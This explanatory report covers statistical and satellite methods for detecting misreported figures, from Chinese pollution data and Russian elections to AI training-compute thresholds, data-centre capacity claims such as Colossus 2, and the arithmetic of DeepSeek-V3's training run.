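Ghanem and Zhang (2013) obtained confidential daily readings from 113 cities for *Effortless Perfection*. They concentrated on PM10, fine particles that were the main pollutant on most bad days. They looked for a drop in the number of readings at 150 micrograms per cubic metre, which corresponds to an index of 100. Beijing had a drop of 8.7 standard errors, while Shanghai had none. Ghanem and Zhang list 61 suspect cities, though nine miss the usual 5 per cent significance level at their main settings. The other 52 are far more than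 the five or six that chance would produce. They repeated the test at 100 and 200 micrograms, where officials had nothing to gain, and found no general pattern of jumps.

The researchers tested the raw readings instead of the published index because the index can hide manipulation. Each index point covers 2 micrograms of sulphur dioxide just below 100, but 6.5 just above it. Even without manipulation, more readings therefore fall on each point just above 100, which can mask the drop that manipulation would cause there. Testing the raw readings flagged 19 cities for sulphur dioxide, while testing the index flagged only four.

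A city can also earn blue-sky days honestly by closing factories or banning cars for a while. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this would make readings cluster below the limit without creating a sharp drop at it, because the city can't control the weather. A city that aims for 140 micrograms might get 130 on a windy day and 155 on a still one. The argument is strong, and it applies to any quantity that the reporter can influence but not set exactly.

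The jump doesn't show how many days were false, so Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China’s Air Pollution*, modelled what the readings near the limit would have looked like without manipulation. They estimated that Beijing had about 208 false blue-sky days over the decade, and that the other cities with a full ten years of data averaged about 94. In an earlier version, *Turning a Blind Eye?* (2018), they point out that the method counts only days when the true reading was slightly over the limit, so it leaves out any larger lies.

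*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found a jump at the blue-sky threshold in figures from 37 large cities. The jump grew after 2003, when the government began using blue-sky days to decide which cities could win an environmental award. But the pollution index still rose and fell with visibility and with satellite measurements of haze, so researchers could use it with care to study pollution trends, though not to count blue-sky days.

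### Round percentages in Russian elections

People who report figures sometimes aim for a round number even when no law sets it as a threshold. In *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014) looked for this in seven Russian federal elections from 2000 to 2012, each with about 95,000 polling stations. They counted the stations where turnout or the winner's share was within 0.05 points of a whole percentage. By chance, this should happen at roughly 19 per cent of stations. For a more exact figure, they simulated each election 10,000 times, with each voter choosing at random according to the probabilities implied by their station's actual result.

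The elections of 2000 and 2003 looked normal. From 2004 onwards, around 1,000 more polling stations than expected had whole-number percentages, and almost 2,000 more did in 2008, which was higher than in any of the simulations. The excess appeared only at percentages above about 70 and was greatest at multiples of five. Results just above a whole number were also more common than results just below it, as if officials had added votes until they reached a target.

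Tired officials rounding their counts wouldn't produce round percentages. The official forms at polling stations record numbers of ballots, not percentages, and getting exactly 85 per cent usually requires a number of ballots that isn't round. When Kobak and colleagues removed stations with counts ending in zero, most of the excess of whole percentages remained. They found no excess at half-percentages, and none at whole percentages in elections in Spain, Germany and Poland. Fifteen of Russia's 83 regions, including Moscow, accounted for nearly all of the Russian excess.

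The existence of fraud is much better established than its size. In *On statistical researches of parliament elections in the Russian Federation, 04.12.2011*, Neretin (2012) accepts that statistics can prove fraud of around 1 per cent in the 2011 election, perhaps slightly more, but rejects attempts to calculate the "real" result. Kobak and colleagues also say their method can't measure the total effect of fraud, since a dishonest polling station needn't report a round percentage and many of its ballots may be genuine.

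### Counts that vary too little

If many people each have a small, independent chance of dying on a given day, the number of deaths follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Real daily counts usually vary more, because infections come in clusters, epidemics grow and shrink, and offices register fewer deaths at weekends. The Poisson variance is therefore a reasonable minimum for honestly reported counts.

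Kobak (2022), in *Underdispersion*, looked for suspiciously smooth figures in the Covid deaths that countries reported to the World Health Organization. In the first week of September 2021, Russia's daily figures were 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793. Their mean is 794.7, so their variance should be at least about 795, but it was 10.6. Only seven of a million simulated weeks with the same mean varied so little. The American figures for that week had a mean of about 1,657 and a variance of more than 130,000.

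Kobak then tested 237 countries and territories over 100 weeks. Since so many tests would produce some false positives, he flagged a country only if it failed in at least 15 weeks or in four consecutive weeks, which would happen by chance to about one country in 1,400. He flagged 17 countries for their death counts and three more for their case counts. Within Russia, 82 of 85 regions failed, compared with none of 60 American health jurisdictions. Nicaragua had reported exactly one death a week since the beginning of 2021. Roukema (2021), in *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts*, had already identified some of the same countries with a related test.

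A laboratory that can process only 500 tests a day might honestly report 500 cases every day. Such limits are unlikely to explain most of Kobak's results, because the results mainly concern deaths, and many of the flat weeks came when numbers were below the country's earlier peaks. Officials might also have spread a backlog evenly over several days, which distorts the daily figures but not the total. The best evidence of more serious misreporting comes from the excess deaths described earlier. Of the ten countries with the most excess deaths per reported Covid death, the top eight failed the variation test. A country can still pass the test while undercounting badly, for example by reporting half of its deaths every day.

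Economic growth is harder to test this way because it isn't a count and has no Poisson minimum. Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu, in *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?* (2016), therefore used household spending as an independent signal. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food. If the food share falls more slowly than official income growth implies, true growth was probably lower and official inflation too low. They found that China's official figures were smoother than reality, understating growth in the 1990s and overstating it in the 2000s. Other researchers may disagree about the direction of the error partly because they studied different years. The method assumes that tastes stay the same and that the analyst has properly accounted for changes in the relative price of food. Smoothness could also come from statisticians who are slow to update their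 prices, without anyone telling them to smooth the figures.

### Training compute near the legal lines

If AI companies under-report training compute to stay below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP or the Californian one of 10^26, we should see more models than expected just below each threshold.

There are too few models to tell. The research group Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and outside analysts put only a few above 10^26 when California's law was new. The totals have grown since, but a test needs models close to the line, and many of these are well above it. In the factory example, 243 reports near the limit would give an analyst about a 79 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. An analyst who assumed that honestly reported models are equally common just above and just below the line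 could compare the counts on each side, but would still need about 55 models close to the line for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. With 20 models, the chance is only 30 per cent.

Errors in outsiders' estimates of training compute make heaping at a threshold even harder to detect. Suppose the typical error is a factor of two. About 44 per cent of the models that actually used 9 × 10^24 FLOP would then appear to be above 10^25, and any sharp edge in the distribution at that threshold would disappear. The companies' own figures would be more precise, but companies notify the European Commission only of models that reach the threshold, so the Commission would have to request documentation for models below it.

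Even a clear heap wouldn't prove that anyone had lied. A company can stay below 10^25 by training a smaller model, stopping training early, or making full use of the exclusions in the Commission's guidelines, for instance by moving some of the work into a larger parent model. The weather argument that Ghanem and Zhang used for Chinese cities doesn't help here, because a developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data and can hit a compute target almost exactly. Honest planning would therefore produce the same sharp edge as false reporting, as it does in the House of Representatives.

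An analyst with figures for enough models could rule out some explanations for a heap. If the law caused it, the heap should appear only after companies knew about the threshold, and there shouldn't be similar heaps at 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. But to tell whether companies trained smaller models or reported false figures, the analyst has to recalculate the compute of individual models from their size and training data, or find out how much hardware the company used and for how long.

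### Danger scores near companies' own limits

Several AI companies have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The company usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it, so a cluster of results just below the threshold would be worth investigating.

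Many of these thresholds are described in words, and no single score determines whether a model has crossed them. Where a threshold is a number, an analyst could divide each score by its threshold to put the scores on one scale. If five companies each released four models a year and published three such scores for each model, there would be 60 scores a year. If one in six were close to its threshold, collecting the 55 that a simple count requires would take more than five years, and by then the companies would probably have replaced the tests.

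A single score just below a threshold is weak evidence that the model's true ability is below it. On a test of 100 questions with a threshold of 50 per cent, a score of 48 has a standard error of about five points, so the model's true ability could easily be above the threshold. A company can also exploit this noise without inventing any figures. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, each run has roughly an even chance of falling below it, so three runs give about an 88 per cent chance of at least one score below the threshold that the company can publish. Readers should therefore ask how many times the company ran the test and whether it reported every run.

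Real changes to the model can also produce a heap here. A developer might remove material about dangerous viruses from the training data until the model scores below the threshold, which is what the threshold should encourage. The company might instead move the threshold and leave the score alone, which is less welcome. A test for bunching at the current threshold wouldn't detect this, but anyone who keeps old copies of the company's safety policy can.

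### Smooth incident counts

The variation test needs far less data, and it suits counts of safety incidents. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance that a given total will be spread perfectly evenly over the quarters is:

| Incidents reported each quarter | Same count for 4 quarters | Same count for 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.003% |

Two years of identical counts would therefore justify questions, even if the company reports only one incident a quarter. A run of zeros would not, because a Poisson process with a very low rate also produces long runs of zeros. A constant count could have an ordinary explanation, such as a review team that only has time to investigate four cases a quarter and postpones the rest. California's emergency office could run this check, but the public could not run it from annual totals.

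Benchmark scores can be almost identical across repeated runs without any manipulation, so the same reasoning does not apply to them. For a model that gets 80 per cent of 500 tasks right, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points, but this is a maximum for repeated runs on the same tasks. A model that always solves the same 400 tasks and always fails the other 100 will score exactly 80 per cent every time.

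## Estimating data-centre capacity from cooling, power and permits

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. The equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. An analyst can count this equipment to estimate, without relying on the company's own figures, how much computing the site could support. The method resembles using night-time light to check GDP, but cooling is much more closely tied to computing than light is to GDP, because chips can't run at full power unless their heat is removed.

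Epoch AI publishes estimates of this kind for data centres around the world. Its *Methodology* explains how its analysts start from a photograph and estimate the number of chips. They begin with things anyone can see and count, then rely on assumptions about what is inside.

### Finding a site and counting its equipment

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from news reports, company announcements, permits or social media posts. A vague location can be enough to find the site. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county for newly cleared land. They recognised the data centres because the buildings looked like an Amazon data centre already identified in Indiana.

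Three features together distinguish a data centre from other large, flat-roofed buildings, such as warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

Most backup generators burn diesel and pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which gives the number of generators and the power of each. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site at its peak, and their combined power is then a second estimate of the site's power. But some companies install much less backup, especially at the largest sites, and their generators would give too low an estimate. Permits also record plans, which companies may change.

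To assess the cooling units, analysts need images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. They count the units and the fans on each one, and identify the type of cooling.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor area it covers. The next two steps are

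IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electrical power available to the computers. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lights and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

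Epoch AI tested the first step on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from these the model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the site states the capacity in a different way, as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute make one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

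144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 per cent. Omaha is one of only two places where Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity, and the model's estimates were almost exactly right at both.

This is good evidence about the towers, but it doesn't test the conversion to IT power. The cooling overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE, so the computers in Omaha could have anything from 175 to 210 MW.

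### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips follows from the power that each one needs:

chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the manufacturer's rating for a single AI chip. The server overhead covers the memory, networking and ordinary processors in the same server. The IT overhead covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For a server built around Nvidia's GB200, the two overheads multiply to about 1.74.

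Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI expresses a site's capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it:

H100-equivalents = chip quantity × FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is the peak speed of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that Epoch AI believes most leading training runs use. Nvidia usually advertises a speed twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip part of the calculation, so Epoch AI halves the advertised figures. Product names can also cause a twofold error, because a GB200 contains two B200 chips, but people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 B200s.

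Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, makes a good worked example because its owner later published a chip count. Elon Musk's company xAI built it, and SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026. In an image from September 2025, described in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), analysts counted 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support 200 MW. If that is IT power, and each chip is rated at 1.2 kilowatts, then

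chip quantity = 200,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 96,000

Each of these chips has a peak speed of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, 2.5 times that of an H100, so the site would have had the equivalent of about 242,000 H100s. According to SpaceX's later filing with the American securities regulator, the first group of chips at the site consisted of about 110,000 GB200s, equivalent to 278,000 H100s, so the estimate from chillers was 13 per cent too low.

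Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, had independently counted 119 chillers in August 2025 and judged them sufficient for roughly 110,000 GB200s. Such close agreement should be read with some care, because Epoch AI cited Musk's earlier posts as part of its evidence when it first listed the site with 110,000 chips (404 Media, *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). The images showed that his number was possible, but Epoch AI did not get it from them alone.

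For most sites, nobody has announced which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers the type from estimates of which chips the owner has been buying. It assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data centre that opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s.

### How far off the estimates can be

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. The errors have been smaller where Epoch AI could compare its predictions with another figure, such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips. In those cases, the predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figure. However, Epoch AI had already used these comparisons to tune the model, so predictions for a new site could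 be less accurate. It more cautiously claims that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

This gives a rough idea of when a company's claim is suspicious. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an honest claim will be at least 1.5 times the estimate about 6 per cent of the time, and at least double it about 0.4 per cent of the time. Studying more buildings at the same site may not help, because if they all have the same model of chiller, the same error affects every one.

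Epoch AI has six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some are direct reports of power capacity, and others come from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. The highest estimate is only 37 per cent above the lowest, which is reassuring, although several of the direct reports could share a source inside the companies.

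The worst known error came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove far more heat for their size. The resulting estimate was 1.5 gigawatts (GW), and the analysts noticed the mistake only because no building of that size could use so much power. A similar mistake that inflated the estimate by half might have looked plausible.

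Colossus 1, xAI's older site in Memphis, has both cooling towers and chillers, and Epoch AI's calculations put its power between about 200 and 500 MW. The published capacity is 300 MW. Almost any plausible claim would fall within a range that wide, though the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents the result as agreement. The site's substations allow a narrower estimate. The local utility had given one substation's capacity as 150 MW, and a newer one looked about the same size in satellite images, which suggests roughly 300 MW in total. The utility had separately announced that xAI would receive a second 150 MW.

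### The gigawatt claim at Colossus 2

On 17 January 2026 Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational, that it was the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and that it would reach 1.5 GW in April. The news site Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* repeated the claim as fact. Two days later Epoch AI replied that the site didn't have enough cooling to run its advertised 550,000 chips at full power, even in winter. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) put the cooling visible in a satellite image at 350 MW.

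Running 550,000 of these chips takes more than 1.1 GW of IT power. Musk may have meant total facility power, a more generous reading because it would require fewer chips. With a peak PUE of 1.4, though, 350 MW of cooling supports at most 490 MW of total power. Even if every cooling unit had twice the capacity that the model predicts, which is the theoretical maximum error, the total would be 980 MW, just short of the claim.

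3DTested's article reports no answer from xAI, only a reply from its chatbot, Grok, suggesting that the launch might be happening in phases.

Epoch AI had also been too optimistic. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published two months before Musk's post, forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total power in February 2026. In January Epoch AI moved the date to May, which proved about right.

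The best evidence on what was actually running came from SpaceX itself. Before selling shares to the public in June 2026, the company had to file a document called an S-1, which described Colossus 2 in stages. Epoch AI matched each stage to the satellite images:

| Date | Chips, from the filing | Power of AI servers, from the filing | IT power (× 1.14) | Support from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
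| October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW | Cooling for 200 MW (September) |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 430 MW | 490 MW | Cooling consistent with the filing |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 830 MW | 946 MW | Cooling for about 850 MW, turbines for about 900 MW |

If Epoch AI has the dates right, SpaceX's own figures imply that Colossus 2 had less than half a gigawatt of IT power three months after Musk announced one gigawatt. In June it was still 110,000 chips short of the 550,000 advertised.

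The 946 MW is the company's figure multiplied by 1.14, so it isn't an independent measurement. The estimates from the cooling and the turbines are independent, and they are slightly lower, though the difference is well within the method's usual error. The S-1 described the last stage as the next phase of expansion, so the June images also showed that the company had built the infrastructure for a phase it had promised investors.

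The post and the filing differ as one would expect, since securities filings face stricter rules. The images can't show what Musk intended. He might have been describing the size of the finished project, although the word "operational" suggests otherwise.

Musk has since made another claim that outsiders can check. On 6 December 2026, TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍* reported a post in which he promised to double the site's IT power in about 30 days. It gives the current figure as 1,246 MW, so the site would reach about 2.5 GW. Colossus 2 had added 300 MW since June, and would now have to add about four times as much in a month. In August, Epoch AI expected 1,531 MW by February 2027. Doubling the IT power would require a lot of new cooling, which should be obvious in images from January.

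### Steel in Ajman and turbines in Memphis

Satellite images are better at showing construction than computing, because analysts can see construction directly but need a model to estimate computing. The Federation of American Scientists followed a 100 MW data centre that Khazna, a Middle Eastern developer, was building in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before already showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site.

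On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that part of the site was bare earth without foundations. Images from late May and June show builders still laying the base of the building, and the metal framework was nearing completion only in August. The Federation suggests that the announcement was either optimistic or timed to make progress look faster, but acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

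The same announcement gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase, although Khazna had originally promised the site would be operating by September 2025. A company trying to hide a delay would be unlikely to publish a date more than a year after the original one, so loose wording seems at least as likely as deceit.

Gas turbines are also easy to count from above. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, hired an aeroplane to photograph Colossus 1 and counted 35 turbines. The Federation calls this a clear violation of a permit for 15, but Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* says xAI had only applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines, which the county approved after the flights. Either way, the site had more than twice as many turbines as the permit or application covered. By October 2025 a satellite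 image showed 12.

The Federation takes the lower number as evidence that xAI was now obeying the rules. It was at that site, but a lawyer for the campaign group told Scientific American that the extra turbines disappeared from Memphis around the time similar ones appeared across the state border in Mississippi, where they power Colossus 2. Checking one site can't show whether a company has got rid of its turbines or is using them elsewhere.

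The company said in January 2026 that it was running 27 turbines in Mississippi. The state regulator counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 by July. Scientific American points out that 69 is more than double the number the company had acknowledged. The January figure seems to have been accurate at the time and later out of date, because 42 of the 69 turbines arrived during 2026, which leaves exactly 27 from before.

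### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Estimates are much less certain without a company filing. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its roofs have few or no cooling towers, which suggests ordinary servers. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space, so they need more cooling.

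Four finished buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power. To decide whether the buildings were in use, the researchers looked for water vapour above the towers and for coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when a fan turns while the satellite is taking the picture. They concluded that three of the four were running.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 170 MW for those three buildings and projects 216 MW once the fourth opens. The latter is lower than the 286 MW of cooling because Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 per cent of the racks are full, the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding development zone. The estimate therefore depends partly on a local figure that nobody has checked by satellite.

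Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month lag, to infer which chips were inside. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90 per cent confidence interval for that total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Even so, no plausible error in counting fans would make Horinger's capacity equal to that of Colossus 2. Horinger is estimated to have about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, and the top of the range would raise that only to about 13 per cent.

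The comparison also shows that capacity estimates depend heavily on the type of chip. In October 2025 Colossus 2 had about 1,160 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while Horinger has about 480. If Horinger secretly contained Nvidia's B200s instead of Huawei's chips, its roof would look the same but its capacity would be more than twice the estimate.

### Chip sales as a check on the total

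Chip sales give a second way to estimate the world total, because only a few companies design nearly all AI chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of each chip sold by its rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. By this estimate, all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW. The 2.5 multiplier is close to the data-centre method's figure of about 2.4, which is an overhead factor of 1.74 times a peak PUE of 1.4.

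If estimates for individual sites added up to more chips than manufacturers had sold, some of the estimates would be wrong. Cottier and Bye ran a version of this check on Horinger. Manufacturers had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and the site would have used 11 per cent of them. That share is believable for one of the largest data centres in China, but half or double it would be too. The check also isn't fully independent, since the researchers used the same sales figures to decide which chips the site contained.

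Estimates based on chip sales depend a good deal on the delay between sale and installation. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a three-month delay means that about a quarter of the capacity ever sold isn't running yet. Sales figures also don't show where the chips went. To estimate that, Epoch AI keeps a separate database of chip imports based on customs records, which is listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*.

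Researchers can also use the sales total to estimate how much computing capacity the satellite work misses. In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites and 44 per cent. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put the coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. That interval implies that 21 to 70 per cent of the world's capacity is at sites outside the database.

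The world total sets only a very loose limit on a single company's capacity. Epoch AI reports, based on company disclosures, that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity in 2025. That would be about 6 per cent of the 30 GW world total, so nobody could tell from the total whether the true figure was 1.5 or 2.5 GW.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to extract the number of chips, their type or how much power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and give a broad idea of capacity. (The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so this isn't an outside endorsement of it.)

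Heim and Pilz were right to be pessimistic about identifying the type of chip from a data centre's cooling equipment. Epoch AI identifies it from sales records and company statements, and the fans don't help. Heim and Pilz seem to have been too pessimistic about estimating power, at least for large sites with outdoor cooling, where an estimate is usually accurate enough to expose a claim that is double the true figure.

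Tracking the spread of computing power includes tracking sites whose owners would prefer to stay unnoticed, but most of the successes come from sites that somebody had already announced or reported. The Federation doubts that analysts can find data centres from scratch, and smaller ones can fit inside ordinary commercial buildings. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips without any obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it. A company or government that wanted to hide capacity could copy that design.

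A data centre without enough cooling for its claimed capacity can't be running all the chips claimed, but one with enough cooling may still be half empty. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks. A developer could put up the building, cooling and power supply for the remaining $12 billion and have a site that looked finished from above. Doing this to deceive would be expensive, but the site would look the same if an honest company were waiting for a late delivery of chips.

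### Who uses the chips, for what, and how hard

The owner of a data centre is often not its user. SpaceX disclosed in a filing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and 2, which is about half of the chips at the two sites based on mid-2026 counts. Attributing all of the chips to xAI would have roughly doubled the estimate of its available computing power and missed a large part of Anthropic's.

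Such deals are often secret, and the public learned the terms of this one because SpaceX was about to sell shares. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) can say only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is "possibly" the user of a large Chinese site that uses Huawei chips.

The equipment outside is also the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering questions from users. A site's capacity therefore puts only an upper limit on the compute that goes into one model, which is what the American and European regulatory thresholds are based on.

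A count of fans also doesn't show how heavily the chips are being used. Cooling has to be sufficient for the hottest day at full load, so the same units are on the roof even when half the chips are idle. Moving fans and water vapour show that something is running, but the Federation notes that analysts can't determine the speed of the fans. Heat might be more informative. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images in which each pixel covers as little as 3.5 metres. The Federation suggests using such images to study heat from roofs, chillers and substations. If that works, analysts could see whether a site is busier in one month than in another, though they still wouldn't know whose model it was running.

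## Checking the arithmetic of a claimed training run

An outsider who wants to check a training run needs figures from the company, because a photograph of a data centre can't show how much computing went into a particular model. If the company publishes enough figures, the outsider can calculate the training compute in two ways and see whether the answers agree.

### Two ways to count the operations

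One way starts from the model. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a parameter takes part in about six operations. Two of them help the model predict the next token, and the other four help the training program work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

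The formula counts only active parameters because many models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and one another. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. This range is for Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections.

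An outsider can look up the chips' peak speed and knows roughly what utilisation to expect, so a company that understates its chip-hours and changes nothing else will seem to have run its chips impossibly fast. A false claim passes this check only if its figures for parameters, tokens, chips and hours are consistent with one another. If the company releases the model's weights (the values of its parameters), anyone can count the parameters.

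### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published all the necessary inputs for DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Counting from the model,

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

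The chip-hours come to about 1.0 × 10^10 seconds, so each chip must have averaged

(3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (1.0 × 10^10) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second

The H800's peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so DeepSeek's utilisation was about 33 per cent. That is near the top of Denain and Wu's range but quite believable. If DeepSeek had claimed one million chip-hours instead, the implied utilisation would have been 92 per cent, which is too high to be believable.

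The same calculation can be run as a prediction. An outsider who knew only the model's size and the amount of text, and used Denain and Wu's range, would have expected between 2.6 and 6.2 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's figure is near the efficient end. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which the chip handles faster. Measured against the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use, utilisation was only about 22 per cent.)

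*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days, or 2.667 million chip-hours. The original report gives 2.664 million for pre-training, a difference of about 0.1 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues also give a higher speed per chip, 3.85 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 39 per cent of the 16-bit peak. Two things explain the whole gap from 33 per cent. They count 250 billion operations per token, while the simple formula gives 222 billion because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. The 2.788 million hours also include 124,000 spent on later stages of training, which used text that isn't part of the 14.8 trillion tokens.

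The arithmetic shows that DeepSeek's account is coherent and physically plausible, but it doesn't independently confirm the account, because DeepSeek supplied the token count, the chip-hours and the daily rate. The check tests only the ratio of tokens to chip-hours, so it can't establish either figure alone, and nobody can count the training tokens by inspecting the finished weights.

The pre-training total also looks calculated rather than read from a log. DeepSeek reports needing 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. The total may therefore leave out time the cluster lost to crashes. DeepSeek says training was stable and never required returning to an earlier version of the model, so any omission is probably small.

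### The dispute over $5.6 million

DeepSeek valued the 2.788 million chip-hours at $5.576 million. In early 2025 many commentators compared this figure with the far larger budgets of American AI companies. Some concluded that DeepSeek had found a drastically cheaper way to develop AI, and others suspected it of hiding chips.

The comparison was unfair. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The dollar amount is also based on an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, not on what DeepSeek paid. At the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu consider reasonable, the same run would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

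Since then, documents from other companies have shown how much a final training run can leave out. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models these companies released, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

| Company | Spending on research and training compute | Share spent on final training runs |
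|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

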